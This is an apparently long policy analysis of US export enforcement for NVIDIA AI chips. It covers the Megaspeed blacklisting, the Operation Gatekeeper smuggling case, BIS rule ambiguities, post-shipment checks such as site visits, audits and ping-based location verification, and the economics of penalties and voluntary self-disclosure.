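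There were reasons for doubt. 自由財經 describes a nearly empty office in Singapore and a shabby storefront outside Kuala Lumpur. Shipping records also showed that most of the chips came through the American arm of a Chinese company that the United States had sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military. Newsmax's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025) names the company as Inspur. A chipmaker that sells through a reseller may know less about the final buyer than the reseller does. Commerce's request for NVIDIA's records covered direct and indirect sales.

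In September 2024, US officials visited a Malaysian data center run by Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix and found some of the chips still in boxes, United Daily News reported. They suspected that the chips might be going to China but had no firm proof. Boxed chips are weak evidence by themselves, since a data center under construction will have equipment waiting to be installed. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

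Bloomberg's review of trade records put Megaspeed's purchases of NVIDIA equipment at about $4.6 billion, and Megaspeed rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Renting to a Chinese company was not necessarily illegal. Investigators therefore have to separate the suspicion that Megaspeed sent chips to China from the suspicion that it bought them for Chinese companies to use elsewhere. Counting the chips in Megaspeed's data centers could test the first suspicion but would not settle the second.

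Accounts also differ on when the sales stopped. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reported that Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after NVIDIA put it on the "no sell" list, and that he asked whether the ban covered Speedmatrix and another subsidiary, PT Megaspeed International. United Daily News wrote in October 2025 that Megaspeed had placed no new orders recently. If McGuire is right, the ban failed either because it left out related companies or because other sellers did not follow it.

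On November 23, 2026, Commerce moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, its export blacklist. ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes the stated reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that Commerce did not say any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable laws, and prosecutors have not charged it. Alibaba, whose Singaporean unit Apex Enterprise Solutions is also on the list, called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

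Sellers now need a license to supply any of the seven, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. McGuire argued that the listing would have almost no effect because Commerce left out a designation that would have extended it to goods made abroad, such as most of NVIDIA's chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* answers that a separate foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. That is convincing for the top chips but leaves a possible gap for weaker ones.

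The listing also gives exporters a public name to check, which they lacked in 2024. The government had suspicions for about two years before it published a name. During that time, a seller deciding alone would have had to reach the same suspicion from its own evidence, and NVIDIA says its evidence suggested the opposite.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Megaspeed bought its chips openly, but the people investigated in Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, allegedly hid what they were shipping. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), the network smuggled at least $160 million of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips and related products out of the United States. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling.

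Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT services company in Virginia, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. They allege that the two men conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company.

The network used straw purchasers to buy the chips for someone else and stored the chips in American warehouses. Its members then allegedly relabeled them with a nonexistent brand and declared them as generic computer parts, with false destinations. Prosecutors say Yuan also helped organize sham inspections to mislead US authorities.

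Sending these chips to China required a license, and the smugglers evaded that requirement. A company that sells chips to a Texas buyer for delivery in Texas is not exporting them, so it has no license to apply for and no export to report. Its only protection is to ask why an unfamiliar American company wants so many data center chips. Arnold & Porter advises companies to identify the end user of AI chips even in sales to American buyers.

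This case shows the limits of licensing more than the dangers of self-reporting. Someone willing to declare an H100 as a generic computer part on a customs form would be just as willing to lie on a report. But the license requirement forced the network to disguise the chips. If exporters could ship chips to some buyers by filing a report, a smuggler could declare the chips honestly and lie only about the buyer. Customs officers would find that lie much harder to detect by inspecting the shipment.

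The Commerce and Justice Departments said in November 2026 that they had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. Prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case linked to a US inquiry into how DeepSeek obtained its chips. These cases are weak evidence of the total amount of smuggling, since they include only schemes that investigators found.

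### When exporters cannot tell what the rules require

A seller that knows everything about its customer can still misapply the licensing rule. For a year after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, companies disagreed about whether they needed a license to supply, say, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company.

The confusion came from the way BIS had written the AI Diffusion Rule. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a license to supply companies with a Chinese parent anywhere in the world. In January 2025, BIS moved that requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the same section as the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older one still applied.

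At least three readings were in circulation:

- In May 2025, Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) wrote that BIS had announced no change to the older controls, including those on companies with a Chinese parent.
- A month later, some chip companies were unsure whether even the 2022 and 2023 chip rules still applied, an official of the Semiconductor Industry Association said in Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is ‘Incredibly Unclear,’ Industry Officials Say* (2025).
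- At the same meeting Felice Laird, a compliance consultant who used to work at Commerce, said she would tell clients to follow the AI Diffusion Rule as published, because it was still in the regulations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed Mondaq's reading by stating that BIS was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. BIS let genuine data center operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice", but it offered no amnesty for past sales and referred companies to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure.

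BIS could have prevented much of this confusion by publishing the same two pages a year earlier. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) warned that companies might have broken the rules inadvertently. When each exporter decides for itself, unclear rules also favor the one with the most permissive lawyer, which can ship while a cautious competitor waits for a license.

The November 2026 rule has at least one similar problem. Its text excludes commercial recommender systems, but Katten found that the introduction says operators serving such systems need a license after 90 days. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

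### The dispute over "for an entity"

BIS went further in November than it had in May. The 2023 control applies to advanced chips "for an entity" that is based in Country Group D:5 or Macau or has its ultimate parent there. Many companies took this to mean chips that such an entity would receive. BIS now says the control "is not, and has never been limited" to recipients, and also applies when such an entity is the real purchaser or majority remote user.

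This older control can apply to much smaller customers than the new limit of 12 million TPP. Suppose a Beijing start-up rents 60 of the 100 H100s in a small data center. It uses less than 1 million TPP, but the older control applies on BIS's reading because the start-up is the main user. If it instead rents 1,000 of the 5,000 H100s in a large data center, it uses about 15.8 million TPP. The new control then applies, but the older one does not, at least not on the ground that the start-up is the main user. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) questions whether companies can continue to rent whole physical servers to Chinese customers.

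BIS has a good argument that the control covers purchasers as well as recipients. The word "for" is broader than "to", and if the control covered only recipients, a Chinese company could pay a Malaysian one to take delivery.

BIS's argument about renters is much weaker. BIS had advised since 2009 that providing computing power was outside the EAR, and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly cover it. BIS's May 2026 guidance on this same requirement also counts against the argument, because it discussed overseas subsidiaries and data center operators but did not mention customers that rent computing power. If BIS had always believed that the control covered those customers, it would probably have said so then.

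The dispute could matter to Megaspeed's suppliers as much as who owned the company. If Alibaba used more than half of the computing power in a Megaspeed data center, the chips could have needed a license under BIS's reading, even if NVIDIA was right about the shareholders. But under the advice BIS had given since 2009, a supplier in 2024 had little reason to ask how much of the data center Alibaba would rent.

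## Checking chips after they have shipped

Even if exporters can ship without a license, BIS can check later where the chips went and who uses them. It can visit the data center or rely on an auditor or the local government. It can also compare the exporter's report with other companies' records, and it may soon be able to locate chips remotely. None of these checks stops a shipment, and several work well only if the exporter told the truth.

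### Visits by American officials

BIS staff look for risky shipments in shipping records, license files and intelligence. An export control officer based abroad then visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and how the buyer uses them. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes three ratings for these checks. "Favorable" means the buyer is following the rules, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of misuse or diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused access.

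An officer who visits a data center can confirm that the chips are there that day and, if the seller has supplied serial numbers, that they are the right chips. The officer needs the operator's records to find out who is logging in from Beijing, because inspecting the servers does not show remote users.

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, nearly all of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. The checks covered every kind of product BIS controls, and export control officers carried out about 88% of them. The International Trade Administration, whose main job is to promote American exports, conducts some of the checks. In a review of firearms exports, GAO, Congress's audit office, found that neither agency had guidance on keeping export promotion separate from end-use checks, though the two duties may conflict.

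At a February 2026 hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that only 11 officers do this work (*RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*). According to an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), one officer often covers several countries, and dozens of countries have none. If 11 officers did 88% of the 1,840 checks, each averaged about 147 in the year, or nearly three a week, which leaves little time to count thousands of chips.

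In-person checks are rare in China. In fiscal 2024, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after shipment, or about one in 10,000. Most of the 1.8 million were probably harmless, so the ratio understates coverage of sensitive goods.

The inspector general's findings on follow-up are more damaging. Of the 642 checks that BIS selected in China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open, and BIS had never carried out 23 of those. In 13 cases, staff had not added Chinese parties with bad check results to a watch list. BIS managers learned about the backlog from the auditors. The 23 missed checks covered only $1.75 million of goods, too little to include a large order of AI servers, but the same staff and computer system would handle checks on AI chips.

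### When the host government will not cooperate

American officers have no right to enter a building in China. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls On China* (2022) describes reports that the Chinese government persistently refused to schedule visits on time. In October 2022 BIS began to penalize the companies it could not visit. Kurland (2024), a senior BIS enforcement official, told the Senate that BIS put 31 parties in China on its Unverified List in 2023 for failing to schedule timely checks. Companies on that list face extra restrictions, and BIS can move them to the harsher Entity List if the host government keeps blocking checks, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022).

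The threat seems to have worked. Checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, which began a week before the policy did. The end of China's pandemic restrictions probably helped too. But the threat matters only to a buyer that wants more American goods, and a front company that already has its chips can just shut down.

### Enforcement staff and money

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 585 positions in 2024, 247 of them in enforcement. Its agents handled an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, according to the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that the administration asked for $303 million for 2026, partly to raise the number of officers abroad from 12 to 30. Congress provided $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027*. David Peters,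 who runs enforcement at BIS, acknowledged in February 2026 that "our resources are spread thin", according to New Kerala's *US Warns of Tough Export Control Crackdown on Dual-Use Tech*.

BIS has requested $450 million for 2027. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* lists 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more export control officers abroad among the new positions. If Congress funded all 40 officers, the overseas staff would more than quadruple.

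Additional staff would still depend on their superiors to act on what they found. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation of Megaspeed after NVIDIA's top lawyer contacted BIS, and that Commerce stalled Megaspeed's blacklisting for months. This is a serious disadvantage of checking after shipment, because the buyer keeps the chips if officials do nothing, whereas a sale that needs a license can't go ahead until they approve it.

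### How many data centers could BIS visit?

Malaysia is a useful test because it is a suspected route for diverting chips and its data centers can be counted. In November 2026, 55 of its 117 approved data center projects were operating, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026).

BIS's 1,840 checks in 73 countries average about 25 per country. The first two rows of the table assume this average for Malaysia. The third assumes one full-time officer there who visits 50 sites a year, about one a week.

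| Visits to data centers in a year | Share of the 55 operating | Share of all 117, once open |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (every check in Malaysia) | 45% | 21% |
| 2 or 3 (a tenth of the checks) | About 5% | About 2% |
| 50 (one full-time officer) | 91% | 43% |

The second row is probably closest to what BIS could do now, since its officers also have to check machine tools, aircraft parts and many other goods. But the third row is encouraging. Large data centers are few and hard to hide, so one more officer could visit most of those now operating in Malaysia every year. Many may hold no restricted chips, and BIS could skip those if it knew which they were.

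The new monthly reports should help with that, but they will not lead an officer to an unreported site, and annual visits leave plenty of time to move chips in between. Prosecutors allege sham inspections in the Operation Gatekeeper smuggling case, so some of what an officer sees may be staged.

Well-chosen visits can still find problems. The State Department runs a similar program for weapons, called Blue Lantern. Just under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavorable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. That rate is high, but it is a poor guide to arms exports in general if officials concentrate on the suspicious ones.

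### Independent audits

In a week on site, an auditor can do more than an officer can in an afternoon visit. The auditor can count the chips, then compare contracts, bills and usage logs to find out who rents them. An audit could also test whether data centers carried out the customer checks that sellers must now keep records of.

Audits could also expand faster than BIS can, because the companies would pay for them. But an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason not to upset the client. BIS accepted a similar arrangement for H200s, where the exporter hires the laboratory that tests the chips. It would be safer for BIS to choose the auditors, send them without warning and have the data centers pay.

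An auditor's access would have to come from a contract or from local law. Many operators have promised their customers confidentiality. Some only rent out space, power and cooling, and may know little about who uses the servers. An audit of such an operator could miss the remote users, so the auditor would also need access to the tenant that owns the chips.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

A host government can inspect a data center on its own territory without an invitation. On November 12, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centers would have to disclose their operators, locations and the number of GPUs (AI chips) they import, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). They would also have to disclose their electricity use. Johari acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported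 GPUs and later reexported them. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) quotes his offer to confirm information for US authorities on request.

The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reported that the bill will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, and that the government expects to introduce it in 2027. The ministry did not yet have details of the data centers' customers in China.

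Electricity use can expose only large discrepancies. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 700 watts, so 10,000 of them could draw about 7 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. If a site that imported 10,000 H100s draws only 1 megawatt, inspectors should visit it. The chips may still be there, because chips often arrive long before anyone switches them on. A draw of 7 megawatts wouldn't confirm that the H100s are there either, because 7,000 of the newer B200s, which NVIDIA rates at 1,000 watts, could draw the same amount, and neither chip always draws its full rated power. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* concludes that reliable verification would take physical audits or some way to track individual chips.

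Malaysia also has mixed motives, because data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of its approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). On November 12 Johari saw no grounds to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that a day later his ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had reexported any chips. Companies have needed a Malaysian permit to export such chips since July 2025, so customs can at least compare permits with what left the country.

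### Other companies' records and insiders

BIS can also check an exporter's report against other parties' records, without a site visit. Suppose a seller reports shipping 2,000 H100s to an American company's data center in Malaysia. The chipmaker has sales records, the server manufacturer knows what it built, and Malaysian customs should know what arrived. If customs recorded 3,000, the seller would need to explain the difference.

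This is one of the better checks because companies that aren't involved in a false report have no reason to make their own records agree with it. It also works when the seller files no report. But BIS has to get the records from several countries, and totals alone can't distinguish illegal trade from legal trade. National Law Review points out that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips after the controls on China began. Officials could use the import figures to decide where to look, but much of the trade may have served Chinese companies that were legally renting computing power.

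US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some AI servers whose shipments they already suspected, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025).

An employee may know things that no document shows, such as that the named customer does not exist. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward and protect people who report export violations to BIS, according to Congress Docket's summary, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, as NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026) reported, but no action has been recorded since that month. Rewards cost little and could uncover fraud at any site, but BIS cannot count on a tip from any particular one. A small front company, for example, may have no employees outside the scheme to report it.

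### Locating a chip by its response time

Location verification would let BIS or a contractor check many chips without a visit. In the leading method, a "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal, or ping, to a chip. The chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

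maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore contacts a chip and gets a reply 4 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The chip could be in Johor, just across the strait, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. A reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

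A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because a delay of 20 milliseconds could mean that the chip is in Shenzhen or that the network in Johor is congested. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, since congestion can only add time. GPS would be more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that its signals often cannot get through data center walls and are easy to fake.

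The method also relies on the chip's proof of identity. If a smuggler could copy the secret key inside a chip, a computer in Johor could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline. The missing reply would give investigators a reason to visit, but it wouldn't reveal the chip's location. A chip that is in Johor also passes the test no matter who is renting it.

Most published evidence concerns feasibility rather than performance on large numbers of chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology is more cautious in *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026. It expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and thinks the method's shortcomings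 have received too little attention. It still recommends pings, backed by physical inspections, as the best available approach, and suggests that companies try different methods before BIS requires one.

CSET also wants one organization to keep track of where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. BIS would struggle to build such a register from the new monthly reports, which do not appear to include serial numbers.

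### NVIDIA's objections

NVIDIA says its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill that would require location checks, replies that the bill explicitly forbids such features. But the passage it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch. This is a good answer to the fear that the government could use the bill to demand a kill switch. It doesn't settle the worry about backdoors, because any software that responds to outside signals may contain flaws that an attacker could exploit.

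The Semiconductor Industry Association claimed in March 2026 that tracking might be infeasible, but that claim now looks weak. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says that NVIDIA's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing and NVIDIA did not comment. NVIDIA's December decision to require location software from some foreign cloud customers also suggests that tracking is feasible.

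Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context, because the server holding it may be part of a complicated chain of companies. This is a fair warning about remote use, but it is a less convincing objection to a test that only has to show whether a chip is still near Johor.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

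The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Eastland reports that lawmakers have agreed to include the bill, with few changes, in the same pending defense package as the AI OVERWATCH Act.

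The Chip Security Act's effect would depend on which mechanism Commerce chose. The July 2025 text in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows pings, on-site audits, or regular certificates in which a company headquartered in the US states that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce could accept a certificate only if the company kept continuous and secure control of the chips. If that option stays in the bill, an American cloud company in Malaysia could receive chips based on its supplier's report and then account for them with its own certificate. No outsider would have to see the chips at either stage.

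The audit option also has a gap. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, points out that the March 2026 text called for "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced. A data center that knows the audit date can borrow chips for the day. That version also gave Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement, so the requirement might not apply until late 2027.

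### Which checks would expose a false report

An exporter can mislead BIS in several ways, and a check that catches one lie may miss another.

| What is false or missing | Checks that could expose it | Checks that would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips' location | Site visits, pings | Power data, unless many chips are gone |
| The number shipped | Chipmaker and customs records | Pings to the reported chips only |
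| The buyer's American parent | Company records, insiders | Chip counts, pings |
| The remote users or their purpose | Audits of contracts and logs, insiders | Chip counts, pings, power data |
| The whole report | Chipmaker and customs records, insiders | Visits that BIS plans from the reports |

Site visits and pings depend most on the exporter's report, because whoever runs them has to know which chips to look for and where they should be. Both can expose a false location, but only for chips that BIS knows about. Chipmakers' and foreign customs records are more useful against a dishonest exporter because they exist whether or not it reports. BIS could combine the two kinds of check by requiring serial numbers in the monthly reports, so that an officer in Johor could compare the chips in the racks with the seller's list.

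## Penalties, voluntary disclosure and deterrence

Checking chips after they ship deters an exporter only if it would be penalized for a bad result. When BIS accepts reports in place of licenses, it must rely on the fear of punishment to prevent sales that officials could otherwise have refused. The maximum legal penalties are high, but they deter little if BIS rarely catches violators or if violators have nothing to lose.

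### What a violation can cost

BIS can fine an exporter up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The fixed amount usually rises with inflation each year, but it stayed the same in 2026 because the government shutdown left officials without price data for October 2025, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains. Twice the value is the higher limit for any transaction worth more than $187,237. A single server with eight H100s can cost more than that, so the maximum fine for most orders of AI chips is twice their value.

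Each willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. That fine is small next to a large chip order, but under the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, a convicted exporter also forfeits the gross proceeds of the sale. On a $100 million order, the forfeiture could be 100 times the maximum fine.

A seller that lies to BIS in a monthly report, or never files one, also commits a violation and risks the same penalties. Anyone who makes a statement to the Commerce Department about a license or "other authorization" must correct it in writing when they learn that a material fact has changed. If that duty covers the monthly reports, a seller that learns in June that its customer has moved the chips out of Malaysia would have to correct the report it filed in January. The duty may not cover them, because the reports support an exclusion from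 licensing, which is arguably not an authorization.

BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from any transaction under the EAR and bars other businesses from taking part in one with it. After certain criminal convictions, the denial can last ten years and extend to related people and companies. BIS can impose a temporary denial for up to 180 days without first hearing from the company, so temporary denial is one of the few penalties quick enough to stop the next shipment.

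In practice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seldom takes away the export privileges of companies that settle. None of the companies in its list of civil settlements for fiscal 2025 lost those privileges outright, though three received denials that BIS suspended on condition of good behavior.

### How BIS sets the amount

BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766* lets officials close a case, send a warning letter, order training and audits, seek a fine, or refer the matter to the Justice Department. They respond more severely if the exporter acted willfully, if its managers knew about the violation, or if the sale harmed national security. An exporter's size, record and compliance program can count for or against it. In fiscal 2025, BIS sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative cases.

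The guidelines also set the starting figure for fines at up to the value of the transaction in ordinary cases and up to the legal maximum in "egregious" ones. Voluntary disclosure halves either figure, and officials then adjust the result. Until September 2024, the starting figure in ordinary cases was also capped, so an exporter that disclosed a violation involving $100 million of goods faced a starting figure of at most $125,000, according to BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024). BIS removed the caps because penalties that low gave companies little reason to invest in compliance.

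Recent penalties vary widely relative to the value of the goods involved. The first three rows of the table come from BIS's case list and the fourth from Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). The value for Applied Materials is half its fine, because BIS charged the maximum, which is twice the value of the transaction.

| Company | Violation | Value of goods | BIS penalty | Penalty ÷ value |
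|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, 2024 | Wafers to a blacklisted Chinese company | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 0.03 |
| Andritz, 2025 | Machine parts to Russia | $3.2 million | $1.6 million | 0.5 |
| Cadence, 2025 | Chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 2.1 |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chipmaking equipment to China | About $126 million | $252 million | 2 |

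BIS says penalties rose 18-fold between 2024 and 2025, from $16 million to $324 million. But Cadence accounts for about half of the 2025 total, counting its $78.5 million criminal fine. Other exporters can learn from a few huge settlements how severe a penalty can be, but little about how likely they are to face one.

### Disclosing a violation to BIS

The procedure for a voluntary self-disclosure depends on how serious the violation is. For a minor violation, such as an immaterial error on an export form, the exporter need only submit a short account, and can report a quarter's minor violations together. BIS closes these cases within 60 days, with a warning letter or no action. For more serious violations, BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure* recommends that the company review up to five years of exports.

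Since April 2023, BIS has also treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as grounds for a larger penalty. A company that reports a competitor can earn credit in any future case against itself.

BIS received nearly 500 self-disclosures in each of fiscal 2022 and 2023, and the number describing potentially serious violations rose by nearly 80%, according to BIS (2024). BIS took this as evidence that its policies were working. But the April 2023 policy was in effect for less than half of fiscal 2023, and new controls on China and Russia had added rules that exporters could violate. BIS's *Reporting of Violations of the Export Administration Regulations* (2026) estimates 660 respondents, but that includes people who report someone else's violations.

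Most voluntary disclosures end without a fine. BIS resolved 98 disclosures in 2005 and imposed administrative sanctions in two of them, according to figures on Export Law Blog. A practitioner said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as Helpful but Questions Remain* (2024) that the vast majority still lead to warning letters. Another warned companies not to rush to disclose, partly because BIS had not made clear which violations it considers minor.

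Companies that disclose serious violations can still face large penalties. Bosch, the German engineering company, told BIS about its shipments of sensors to Huawei, cooperated with the investigation, and agreed to a $36.2 million penalty in June 2026, according to BIS. GlobalFoundries received a much smaller penalty. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity* describes what appears to be its case, in which a data entry error kept a blacklisted company out of the exporter's screening system and self-disclosure greatly reduced the penalty. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warns that if the government punishes disclosures more aggressively, companies may prefer to fix problems without reporting them.

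### Disclosing a crime to the Justice Department

The Justice Department handles willful violations and has become more lenient toward companies that report their own. According to *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures* (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026), the department's National Security Division used to offer these companies less than other divisions did because it regarded export and sanctions offenses as uniquely serious. A department-wide policy replaced the division's own in March 2026. *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions* (Abrams, 2026) explains that this changed the presumed outcome from a non-prosecution agreement, under which a company avoids charges as long as it keeps its promises, to prosecutors declining the case altogether.

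Bosch was the first company to benefit from this at the National Security Division, according to Fox Rothschild's *DOJ's Corporate Enforcement Policy Is Tested and Shows Self-Disclosure Works* (2026). Bosch still had to give up some of its profits. It actually paid about $3.6 million of that sum, and BIS reduced its own penalty by about the same amount. A company that may have committed a crime should disclose it directly to the division, according to Akin's *DOJ National Security Division Clarifies Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process* (2026).

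Because the policy protects companies but not the people who run them, an executive who approved an illegal sale may have a personal reason to keep quiet even when disclosure would be best for shareholders.

### When a violation pays

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) is the starting point for most economic work on deterrence. In its simplest form, the argument is that a violation is unprofitable when:

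probability of detection × penalty > gain

"Detection" here has to include proving the violation and collecting the penalty. If the fine is twice the shipment's value and the gain from the violation is half its value, the probability of detection must exceed 0.5 ÷ 2, or 25%, to deter the violation.

The chance of detection needed to deter a violation depends heavily on the gain. If the gain is a tenth of the shipment's value, a 5% chance is enough, but if it is three-quarters, the chance must be 37.5%. NVIDIA's gross margin is roughly three-quarters, but its gain from an illegal sale would usually be much smaller. If it can sell the same chip to a lawful customer, it gains only the extra amount the illegal buyer would pay. A smuggler with no lawful customers gains the whole profit, so the same penalty deters it less.

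The next table uses a hypothetical $10 million shipment with a $5 million gain, and invented figures for the cost of prison, lost business and the front company's assets.

| What the seller loses if caught | Total cost | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| A fine equal to the shipment's value | $10 million | 50% |
| A fine of twice the value | $20 million | 25% |
| A fine of twice the value, plus the $10 million proceeds | $30 million | 17% |
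| A fine of twice the value, plus prison, which the owner would pay $30 million to avoid | $50 million | 10% |
| A fine of twice the value, plus $40 million in profits on other exports | $60 million | 8% |
| Everything a front company owns | $2 million | No probability is high enough |

Delay weakens all of these penalties. If the seller pays the fine five years after the sale and discounts future money at 10% a year, the 25% in the second row rises to about 40%.

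Losing export privileges should worry an established company more than any other penalty, but BIS would find it hard to impose on the largest ones. A ban on NVIDIA would also hurt the American cloud companies that depend on its chips for their foreign data centers. The threat is most credible against a midsize distributor, which has lawful business to lose and competitors that could replace it.

Prison is harder to treat as a business expense than a fine is. BIS investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal 2025, but many were for smuggling guns or aircraft parts, and none in the published list concerned AI chips. One man received four months for sending semiconductor manufacturing equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company. Those sentences came before most of the large chip-smuggling cases reached court, so they may understate the current risk of prison.

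Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* reports that BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters, considers the current maximum fines too low. Doubling them to four times the shipment's value would cut the probability of detection needed for deterrence from 25% to 12.5% for sellers able to pay. Nobody knows whether the actual probability is above or below either figure, because BIS can count only the violations it finds. Its post-shipment checks cover very few exports, though tips and intelligence also expose violations.

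### When it pays to confess

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell added confession to this model in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A violator can stay silent and risk the full penalty, or confess and pay a smaller one for certain. A violator who cares only about the average penalty will confess if the reduced penalty is no more than the expected penalty for staying silent.

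A seller facing a $20 million fine and a 25% chance of detection has an expected penalty of $5 million, so it should be willing to confess in exchange for any penalty up to that amount. If the government charges exactly $5 million, violators pay the same on average as before, so deterrence is unchanged. But investigators no longer have to find the violators who confess, and can concentrate on everyone else. Violators who dislike risk are also better off paying a known amount.

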